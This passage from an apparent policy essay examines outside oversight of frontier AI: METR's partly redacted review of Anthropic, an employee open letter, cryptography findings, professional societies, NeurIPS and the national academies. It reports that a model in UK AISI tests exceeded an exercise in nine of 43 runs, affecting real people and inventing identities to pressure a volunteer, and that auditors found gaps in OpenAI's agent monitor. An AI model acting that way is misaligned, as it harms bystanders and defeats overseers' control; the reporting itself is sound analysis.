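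Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. In his view, the internal scores of unreleased models rule that out. This is good evidence that judging frontier AI requires access to it, at least for questions about where the technology is heading.

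According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public cannot check it. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

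METR could still contradict Anthropic in public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the version METR read was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on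 what it had observed in current ones, so it is not clear that METR's review led to the announcement.

METR's work was also limited for reasons other than trade secrets. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

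METR's conclusions deserve some trust because it has repeatedly criticized Anthropic and discloses its own conflicts of interest and doubts. But scientists usually earn trust by letting others repeat their work, and no other team can repeat this work. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence, which would at least let people Anthropic did not choose examine it.

### A letter from inside the companies

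In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in an attempt to do something that biologists had done through their academy. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could learn to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

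The Berg letter had eleven signatories, while this one had 1,134 at launch (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later 1,324, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-founded the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led the campaign for a slowdown, and that the industry's own founders and chief scientists were now taking it up. The signatories probably had as much expertise in their field as the participants at Asilomar had in theirs.

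The employees' open letter was less independent. The Academy had endorsed the Berg group, whereas Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees' endorsements came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording. The biologists had interests of their own, including an undisclosed patent application, but they did not ask their employers to approve the text.

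Many of the employees also withheld their names. akrolsmir (2026), who posted a copy of the list online on the first day, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. Their reasons are unknown. In a 2024 letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies, according to The Hill. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. That worry probably persists, although it takes less courage to sign a letter that one's chief executive has also signed.

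The two groups also asked for different things. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They left open when anyone should use those tools, and their letter didn't ask anyone to stop work. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request by reporting it as a plea to the government to slow AI down.

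A biologist in 1974 could comply with the Berg letter by choosing a different experiment, and would lose perhaps a few months. OpenAI can continue without an engineer who stops work on its next model, and its competitors would carry on if OpenAI itself stopped. The AI signatories made this point, which is why they addressed a government. Even the US government could not deliver what they wanted alone, because it also had to work on companies abroad.

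The letter was still useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Before July, a researcher who privately favoured slowing down might not have known how many people at rival companies agreed. Scientific conveners create this kind of common knowledge in their fields by bringing people together. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

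### The calls to slow down in September

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September, a run of incidents in which models misbehaved and signs that progress was speeding up had convinced a number of researchers and executives that development needed to slow down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace covers the year up to October, which is too long a period to show whether the pace changed much after the reported slowdown.

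In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not other companies did. In October Anthropic announced that METR had begun such work, and set conditions for evaluators: they should have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

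Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. He argues that METR has too few staff and shares an office building with people who work at AI companies, ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. His main objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR's November reports partly address the concern about independence, because METR used its access to dispute something Anthropic had told the public. But the reports don't give METR more power. Anthropic kept the right to redact, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors or delete most of their findings.

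The company leaders' calls for restraint carried more weight in one respect than any academy's would have, because the leaders could themselves slow the development of a frontier model. But each could speak for only one company, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Their companies were also ahead in the field, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether a slowdown would benefit them.

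### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, which protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. They told the US government. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

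The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, a claim that probably few people outside the two companies and the government could check.

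Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, but argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause leaves defenders less time to build replacements. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the weaknesses are to find, and outside cryptographers cannot judge that without seeing them.

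Like the biologists of 1973, the companies found a hazard during their research and reported it to an outside body. The biologists went to an academy and published their letter, so other scientists could debate the danger from the start. The companies went to a security agency, and the public learned of the request for a pause from a newspaper. The companies had decent reasons for this, since describing a flaw in a code can be enough to let someone exploit it, whereas the Berg letter gave nobody a new weapon.

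Outside scientists have sometimes taken part in such decisions despite secrecy. Around 1980 the agency's director worried that academic papers on cryptography could harm national security. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group that included mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the problem with the agency. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publication. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, and others in the field also disliked the idea. But scientists whom the recommendation would affect had helped write it. They could do so because they worked for universities and were free to publish or withhold their results, whereas in 2026 the findings belonged to companies.

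### Government testers and the example of drugs

Some independent scientists can examine frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does so regularly and publishes results that companies would not have chosen. In August 2026 it reported on a hacking exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) summarises the institute's finding that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to put pressure on a volunteer who maintained real software. The report was also awkward for the institute, which had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its standard practice at the time. Two nonprofits,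 METR and Redwood Research, have also worked inside OpenAI, where they spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several.

Some people have both some access and some independence, but they have no right to either. AISI and its American counterpart test models before release because companies let them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which left the public with only the company's word that they worked. Transformer adds that a company has no obligation to act on what the evaluators tell it.

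The drug industry complicates the argument. A pharmaceutical company knows far more about its new medicine than anyone else. It owns the compound, pays for the trials and employs many of the experts. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell it. Since 1962 the law has required manufacturers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works. The agency's reviewers can reanalyse the trial data and its inspectors can visit the factories and clinics, and a company that refuses cannot sell the drug.

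In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of drugs the agency had approved between 1938 and 1962, when the law required evidence only of safety. Panels of specialists reviewed more than 3,000 products, using published research, the agency's files and evidence from the manufacturers. The FDA eventually found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The panels could do this work without owning a drug factory, but they needed a government agency that could obtain the manufacturers' evidence and take ineffective drugs off the market.

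Private ownership of expertise therefore explains why outside scientists have to ask companies for access to frontier AI, but not why companies may refuse or strike out what they dislike. They can do this because governments have not passed laws against it, and governments could pass those laws without moving any researchers or computers to universities.

Access on the FDA's terms would still leave two difficulties, the first of which is speed. A drug stays the same while reviewers study it, but Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time METR published its verdict on the company's July models.

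Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If a model scores well on a safety test, they can't easily tell whether its training made it safe or just taught it to pass. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the science of losing control over AI "nascent" and thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". The Academy's drug panels could ask whether a medicine had done better than a placebo in a controlled trial, a method that medical researchers had spent decades developing. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers elsewhere can begin to develop similar methods for AI.

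## Professional societies and conferences with little hold on AI researchers

Companies might publish more of that evidence if their researchers belonged to a profession that required it. A doctor whose employer wants her to hide a drug's side effects can point to rules that bind every doctor, and breaking them could end her career. AI researchers have societies with codes of ethics and conferences with ethics rules, but a researcher who ignores all of them can keep building frontier models.

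### What makes a profession

A profession, in the strong sense, controls who may do a kind of work. People enter through examinations or supervised training, all members are bound by a code, and anyone expelled for a serious breach may no longer practise. Medicine and law work roughly this way in most countries, although the power to expel usually comes from the state. In the United States, only state medical boards, not the American Medical Association, can revoke doctors' licences.

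A code can also benefit the association that writes it. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about computing, observe that professional associations have used codes to establish their status, or to regulate members and so persuade the public "that they deserve to be self-regulating".

AI research has professional codes, but nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no society can stop an employer from hiring someone it has expelled. Molecular biologists such as Paul Berg were not licensed either, and the National Academy of Sciences could not have barred a biologist who ignored the 1974 pause from working. The lack of licensing therefore can't explain on its own why AI has no scientific body to convene its researchers. Biologists depended on funders and journals that took scientific bodies seriously, and an AI society could also be influential if researchers needed something it controlled.

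### What the societies can do to a member

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, is the main international society for computer scientists. It had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries when it revised its code of ethics in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. Professional membership requires only dues and either a bachelor's degree or two years' full-time experience, according to ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*. Under the code, members must avoid harm and evaluate the risks of the systems they build, and violations are "inconsistent with membership".

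ACM's enforcement procedures set out penalties that are serious on paper, from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in its journals and proceedings, and finally expulsion. If a case goes to the full council, three-fourths of all council members must agree to a penalty. The chair of the ethics committee and the chief executive may also decline any complaint, for example because another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in it. ACM could easily use that reason to avoid a dispute about safety inside an AI company.

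ACM seldom uses these powers. One of its committees reported in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that it received five to ten complaints a year under the code and found two to five of them fit to investigate. Complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, ran to about 100 a year. At most, then, about one member in ten thousand drew a complaint under the code each year. This is probably because few people think of the code as a way to stop harmful work, though it may be that computer scientists rarely break it. Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that expulsions under the previous code "didn't happen a lot", and described the new approach to violations as "We'll talk to you about it."

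Enforcement also carries legal risks. When ACM considered telling more people about the violations it found, a law firm warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Accusing an engineer at a wealthy company of building something dangerous would be much riskier.

A code of ethics might still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 ethically awkward situations. Some participants were first told to consider ACM's code, but this had no observable effect on their answers. The situations were hypothetical, and the experiment could not show how people behave when they expect a penalty, but it gives little reason to think that the text alone restrains anyone.

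The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has similar powers. Under its bylaws (IEEE, 2022), a material violation of its code can bring censure, loss of a senior grade, suspension or expulsion. Two-thirds of a hearing board must find that the member did wrong, and two-thirds of the directors present must agree. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension under this procedure, for breaking a clause about harassment. A hearing board can judge harassment from testimony, but it would find it much harder to judge whether an engineer should have helped to release a model, and the evidence usually belongs to the employer.

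The IEEE may also support engineers whose livelihood is in danger because they followed its code. This could help an employee of an AI company who wants to report a risk despite a confidentiality agreement. But the IEEE is not required to provide this support, and its bylaws do not guarantee money or a new job.

The IEEE has more influence over companies through its technical standards. Manufacturers follow its Wi-Fi standard because a laptop built without it would not connect to other people's networks. In 2021 the IEEE also published IEEE 7000, a standard for considering ethical values when designing a system. A company can sell a working product without following IEEE 7000, so it needs another reason to comply, such as a law or a customer's contract.

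The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the society closest to the field. Under its bylaws, people join by having an application accepted and paying dues, and two-thirds of its Executive Council can expel a member after a hearing. AAAI adapted its code of ethics from ACM's and describes it as expressing "the conscience of the AI profession". One provision, which could have large consequences, requires developers to reassess a system frequently or not deploy it if nobody can reliably predict its future risks. This seems to apply to Anthropic's models, since METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in them.

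AAAI's code would be hard to enforce when a company develops a frontier model, because the code covers individuals. Hundreds of employees may contribute to the model, and the company's executives decide when to release it. AAAI could expel a researcher for taking part, but the company would still have the model and the researcher would probably keep their job.

### Two panels and a new association

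AAAI has twice brought researchers together to discuss the future of their field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel saw no need to stop any experiments. Most members doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, though they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

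The second panel came after AI had become a major industry. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president and a researcher at IBM, chaired its 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed 475 people in the field. Its report, AAAI (2025), covers 17 topics, including reasoning, hardware, ethics and safety, geopolitics and the role of universities. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a series of video discussions that followed, the first on artificial general intelligence. The panel aimed to chart the direction of research and made no request comparable to the Berg letter's.

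Another computing body, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), was working on the same subject at the same time. It held round tables with AAAI fellows during and shortly after the conference at which Rossi announced the report. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) attributed its ideas to the authors alone, "and not the individuals with whom we spoke". Some of the field's most distinguished researchers thus gave their views in two parallel exercises, neither of which produced a position that the field had agreed on.

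The newest society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, is the only one of these bodies founded specifically to address AI safety and ethics. Led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the association might hold promise but lacked a track record, and that it was too early to tell what its function would be. A society that attracts people already worried about safety may also struggle to speak for those who aren't.

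### Conferences as gatekeepers

AI researchers can ignore a society more easily than a conference. In computer science, the leading conferences do much of what journals do in biology. They review full papers and reject most of them, and universities and companies consider accepted papers when hiring. The most prestigious is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024 and over 25,000 submissions in 2025. It ranks seventh among publication venues in all of science by one Google Scholar citation measure.

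In 2020 the organisers used this position to require a broader impact statement in every paper. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, good and bad, although those with purely theoretical results could write that they foresaw none. Reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement, but they could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Ethics specialists then examined it and advised the programme chairs, who could reject it on those grounds.

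After one year, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021 that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. They kept the ethics review and later added a code of ethics. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all the 2020 statements for a study published in 2022, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. Authors had little reason to write a thorough statement when they could not have a paper rejected for a thin one. The International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading venue, now requires impact statements too.

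These rules probably made researchers more used to writing about harm, and the ethics review can catch problems that are visible in a paper, such as data collected without people's consent. But the review happens after the work is finished, whereas NIH-funded gene splicers needed approval before they started. NeurIPS also reviews only what people submit, so a company can release a frontier model to millions of customers and publish a technical report on its own website without any conference review.

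### Stem cell researchers and their journals

Like ACM, the International Society for Stem Cell Research cannot license anyone, but its guidelines matter even to scientists who have never joined. The guidelines, first published in 2006, sort experiments by how much oversight they need and forbid some outright, such as placing a model of a human embryo grown from stem cells into a womb. The society tightened the rules on these models in 2025 as laboratories got better at making them.

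Journals in the field, including the society's own, ask authors to follow the guidelines, and some funders do the same. A biologist who ignores them may be unable to publish the result or pay for the next experiment. This pressure is especially useful in the United States, where federal law bars government money for research that destroys human embryos, so the conditions on NIH grants don't cover much of the work. Journal editors can apply the guidelines fairly easily because the society has described the forbidden experiments precisely.

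Enforcing a society's rules through publication fails when people don't need to publish. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has warned patients for years about clinics that sell unproven treatments, but many of these clinics are still in business because their income comes from customers. In this respect, AI companies are more like the clinics than like research laboratories. If NeurIPS adopted equally precise rules and applied them strictly, the rules would bind academics and cover the companies' published research, but not the most capable systems.

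### Bommasani's case for NeurIPS

A conference could also try to influence governments, which do have power over companies. This is the idea behind Bommasani's proposal. He distinguishes three tasks: evidence generation, evidence synthesis and consensus formation. Evidence generation is ordinary research. Evidence synthesis means collecting and summarising what is known, without settling what the field agrees on. Consensus formation is an organised process in which experts work out what they agree on and record where they disagree. He thinks AI has plenty of evidence generation and some good examples of synthesis, above all the *International AI Safety Report*, but he finds "a complete void" in consensus formation.

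A summary can leave an official with ten studies that point in different directions. Someone still has to get the experts to debate those studies and find out which disagreements remain. Bommasani does not want the *International AI Safety Report* to take on this work too, because the report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months.

He chooses NeurIPS because it can bring AI scientists together better than any other body, which would make the process legitimate, and because it has the reputation to represent them to outsiders, which would make the result credible. Other conferences draw on a narrower range of subfields. The international AI summits attract heads of government, but political priorities change from one summit to the next and scientists are not in charge. He also warns that rival efforts, usually harmless in research, can damage attempts to reach consensus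 by splitting the field into separate conversations. The overlapping AAAI and CCC exercises show how easily that can happen.

For a model he looks to the UN's climate panel, whose authors reach agreement by discussion and record their uncertainty and dissent. He then suggests three inexpensive pilots to find out whether NeurIPS should go further:

- A standing working group of leading researchers and policy specialists would run discussions all year and present its conclusions at the conference.
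- A special track, for one year at first, would invite papers that help to settle disagreements, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of why studies conflict.
- The main programme would include debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after to measure how far the community agrees.

Bommasani gives two examples of questions to start with. The first is which evaluations, or tests of a model's abilities and risks, deserve trust. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. They could establish which tests measure what they are supposed to, how much each costs to run, and where no adequate test exists, as may be the case for some biological risks. Regulators would still have to decide how much expense to impose on companies.

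This is his best example, because the law already leaves a gap that scientific advice could fill. A European regulator could make an agreed list of evaluations the standard companies have to meet, much as NIH did with the Asilomar recommendations. That would give the list a route to adoption that AI's professional codes lack.

The second question is where to set the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers defend such limits, others think compute is a poor guide to danger, and still others would accept it alongside other measures. Training compute is fairly easy to measure but may be a poor indicator of risk, while the way people use a released model is a better indicator but is hard to observe. Researchers who disagree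 about the best threshold might still agree on these trade-offs, or on a hybrid that uses both compute and test results.

### Two objections

Bommasani expects many people at NeurIPS to say that policy is none of the conference's business. He replies that the conference already helps to form scientific consensus through peer review, that it accepts papers on AI policy, and that its scope has always grown. The last two points are fair. The first is weaker, because accepting a paper commits NeurIPS to very little. Every year reviewers accept papers that contradict one another, and nobody takes those papers for the conference's own opinion. A statement in its name would be a new kind of act, and members who disagreed could reasonably ask who had authorised it.

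The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before sustained work brought their views closer, and that the difficulty is no reason not to try. He adds that opponents can share practical aims, such as better ways to measure what models do, and can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty even if they can't yet resolve it. For example, many researchers agree that the risk of openly releasing a model should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers, but disagree about how much that is.

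This is persuasive for evaluations and thresholds. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risk, where Bommasani himself notes a danger. Critics of the climate panel have argued that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes that everyone can quantify and plays down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, so a careful process could produce solid advice on testing and very little on the dangers that led people to ask for advice.

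### Industry money and staff

The proposal is weakest on industry. Bommasani concedes in a footnote that many attendees come from companies, that the make-up of NeurIPS's leadership is a concern, and that the conference relies heavily on the AI industry for funding. He believes NeurIPS can manage these problems much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

But those conflicts are small and separate. If a reviewer works with an author, the organisers give the paper to one of thousands of other reviewers. On a policy question, a large share of the best-informed people would have the same conflict. A company whose models fall just above a threshold gains if the threshold rises, and every developer gains if the recommended tests are cheap or easy to pass. The conference's sponsors therefore have money at stake in both of Bommasani's opening questions. NeurIPS could exclude their employees,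 but it would lose much of the field's knowledge of frontier models, and the companies could still withdraw their sponsorship if they disliked a conclusion.

Biologists had conflicts of interest at Asilomar too, but public agencies paid for that meeting, and the Academy has outsiders review its reports. NeurIPS could likewise fund the working group with public or charitable money and send drafts to reviewers with no ties to the industry. It could also publish each member's employer and shareholdings, and let company scientists give evidence but not vote. These measures would be stricter than the rules for reviewing papers, and Bommasani does not propose them.

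NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted any of the three pilots by early December 2026. Its closest equivalent is a position paper track, introduced in 2025, whose call for papers mentions regulation, copyright and the monitoring of released models. Researchers can use it to argue about policy in front of their colleagues, but each paper represents only its authors' views, and the track has no procedure for determining which arguments the field accepts.

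## National academies that study AI piecemeal

AI researchers could take their worries to the National Academy of Sciences, as gene-splicing researchers did in 1973. The Academy and the national academies for engineering and medicine have published on AI for years. But each of their studies covers one use or one danger of AI, and the academies have not asked the developers of frontier models for anything like the 1974 pause.

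### What the US academies have produced

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines in its opening pages the several kinds of document the academies publish. A consensus study report gives a committee's agreed view, must pass independent review, and represents the academies' position. Workshop proceedings only record what participants said. In a rapid expert consultation, a few specialists discuss a narrow subject in their own names and make no policy recommendations.

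The report on work is a consensus study, but the National Academies had specified in the committee's instructions that it would "not provide recommendations". Congress requested the report in the defence act for 2021, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Ten experts, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, reviewed what researchers knew about AI's effects on productivity, jobs and inequality, and listed the data they still lacked.

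The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommended ways for the United States to benefit from AI in biotechnology while limiting the threats. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed the Defense Department to commission the study. Its scope was narrow. According to the National Academies, it had to consider AI tools for biological design, the data used to train them, and infectious threats on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic, and general-purpose models such as Claude were at most a side issue.

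In June 2026 the National Academies published a rapid expert consultation, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). Bliss, England and Vigna expected AI to favour attackers at first, because finding and exploiting a flaw is easier to automate than coordinating repairs across an organisation. They thought that restricting access to the best models might give defenders some time but would not work for long. This is close to advice, although the academies had ruled out any "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice".

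Two months earlier, the academies held a two-day meeting on securing AI systems at the request of the National Science Foundation. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) reports that the speakers included people from Microsoft and Meta and that the meeting would inform an issue paper on research priorities. Such a paper may affect which projects win grants, but it doesn't give companies guidance on protecting their models.

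The academies come closest to setting norms when they address people who use AI. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences and two partner organisations convened 24 experts, whose editorial asked scientists, among other things, to disclose their use of AI and verify its output. The National Academies' *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2024) quotes Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, as hoping the editorial would "prompt reflection among researchers". Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, call for the academies to set up a strategic council on the responsible use of AI in science.

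More than two years after the editorial, the academies were still recruiting for their closest equivalent to such a council. COSSA's *Call for Experts* (2026) invited suggestions until 30 September. According to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, the new committee will hold public sessions, and a small group of experts will write issue papers on subjects such as authorship and peer review. An existing council on research integrity had already held a panel on the use of AI in science at a 90-minute meeting, according to the meeting's agenda, the National Academies' *Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust* (2025).

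Medicine has moved a little faster. The National Academy of Medicine published a code of conduct for AI in health care in May 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the National Academies' list of their work in the field. Becker's Hospital Review's *National Academy of Medicine to launch AI patient safety initiative* describes a separate two-year project on preventing harm to patients.

Institutions such as journals and hospitals could plausibly adopt norms for people who use AI. A journal can reject a paper whose authors hid their use of AI, and a hospital can make its doctors follow a code. The academies know the editors and hospital directors who would do this, many of whom are members. They have no such connection to the managers who decide when an AI company releases a model.

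### No study of frontier AI as a whole

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists the academies' work on AI in research, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity. The academies' own longer list adds weather forecasting, transport, electricity and schools. Neither list includes a study of frontier AI as a whole. Such a study might cover how developers should test a new model, what would justify delaying its release, or how far companies should let AI automate their own research.

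Dividing the subject makes sense because an economist who studies wages has little to say about viruses, and a Defense Department official needs an answer about biological weapons, not about AI in general. The Berg letter was even narrower than the academies' AI reports, but its signers chose the experiments they thought most dangerous and addressed everyone able to do them. The academies' AI topics, by contrast, mostly reflect what a government agency or a donor wanted to know.

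Important questions can therefore be left out of every study. The National Academies' publication on cybersecurity largely left out cryptography because it was one of several subjects that might need separate analysis. Less than six months later, the National Security Agency's request to OpenAI and Anthropic became public.

### Who chooses the questions

A study usually begins with a sponsor, often a federal agency. According to the National Academies, their staff and the members of one of their boards agree with the sponsor on the study's length, its cost, and a statement of task, which sets the questions it will answer. The National Academies say staff seek nominations for the study committee, which serves for that study alone, only after the project has funding. Once the committee has a draft, outside experts send it anonymous comments. The National Academies ask these reviewers to check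 that the committee has answered every part of the statement of task and has not gone beyond it.

According to the website PolicyRisk, the sponsor pays for a study but can't control its conclusions or delay publication. But the sponsor helps write the questions, and the reviewers hold the committee to them. The experts on AI and jobs could not have switched halfway through to studying the loss of control of AI, even if they had come to think it was more urgent.

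The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* would also be an obstacle for a sponsor who wanted a study of catastrophic risk. The academies want each project to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. They decline work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and avoid projects that "would require us to make value judgments". The evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is thin, partly because companies keep much of it private. Nobody can recommend slowing AI down without judging how much risk the benefits justify.

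Berg's group conceded that the risks it feared were only potential, so it might have failed the same tests. The academies' rules are understandable, because advice that looks like advocacy damages their credibility. Their guidelines for reviewers also let a committee rely on value judgments if it acknowledges them and gives reasons. But an institution that waits for sufficient evidence will tend to respond late to new dangers.

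The academies can act without an outside sponsor. They are paying for the new committee on AI in science themselves, and no government department requested the 1974 pause. But biologists had asked the Academy for help, while the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter turned to the US government. If AI researchers had gone to the Academy in similar numbers, its leaders would have found it hard to refuse on the grounds that nobody had commissioned a study.

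People may not think of the Academy partly because computer science has no academy of its own. The National Academy of Sciences has a section for computer and information sciences, the National Academy of Engineering has one for computer science and engineering, and a few specialists in medical computing belong to the National Academy of Medicine. The National Academies' Computer Science and Telecommunications Board oversees many studies on computing. When the report on work came out, four of the board's eleven members belonged to the engineering academy and none to the Academy of Sciences.

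This scattering probably matters less than the lack of a request. Committee members don't have to belong to any academy, and about 6,000 experts volunteer each year, so the academies can find computer scientists. But Philip Handler, the Academy's president in 1973, was a biochemist and could turn to a fellow biochemist, Paul Berg. Neil Shubin, who succeeded McNutt in the summer of 2026, is a palaeontologist and would have to rely much more on other people's judgment about whom to call.

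### Eighteen months in a fast field

A typical study takes 18 to 24 months, according to PolicyRisk. The committee on work first met in March 2023 and published its report on 21 November 2024, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024). That was about 20 months after the first meeting, but nearly four years after Congress asked for the study. The life sciences study took just under 17 months from the president's order to publication in March 2025.

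AI changes a great deal during a committee's study. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If a study takes T months and the doubling time is d months, complexity grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). An 18-month study spans about 2.6 doublings at the slower rate and 4.5 at the faster one, so complexity grows between six-fold and 23-fold. The same formula gives the other figures below.

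| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's group, first meeting to published letter | 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Typical study, lower estimate | 18 | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| Study on AI and work, first meeting to release | 20 | 7-fold | 32-fold |
| Typical study, upper estimate | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |

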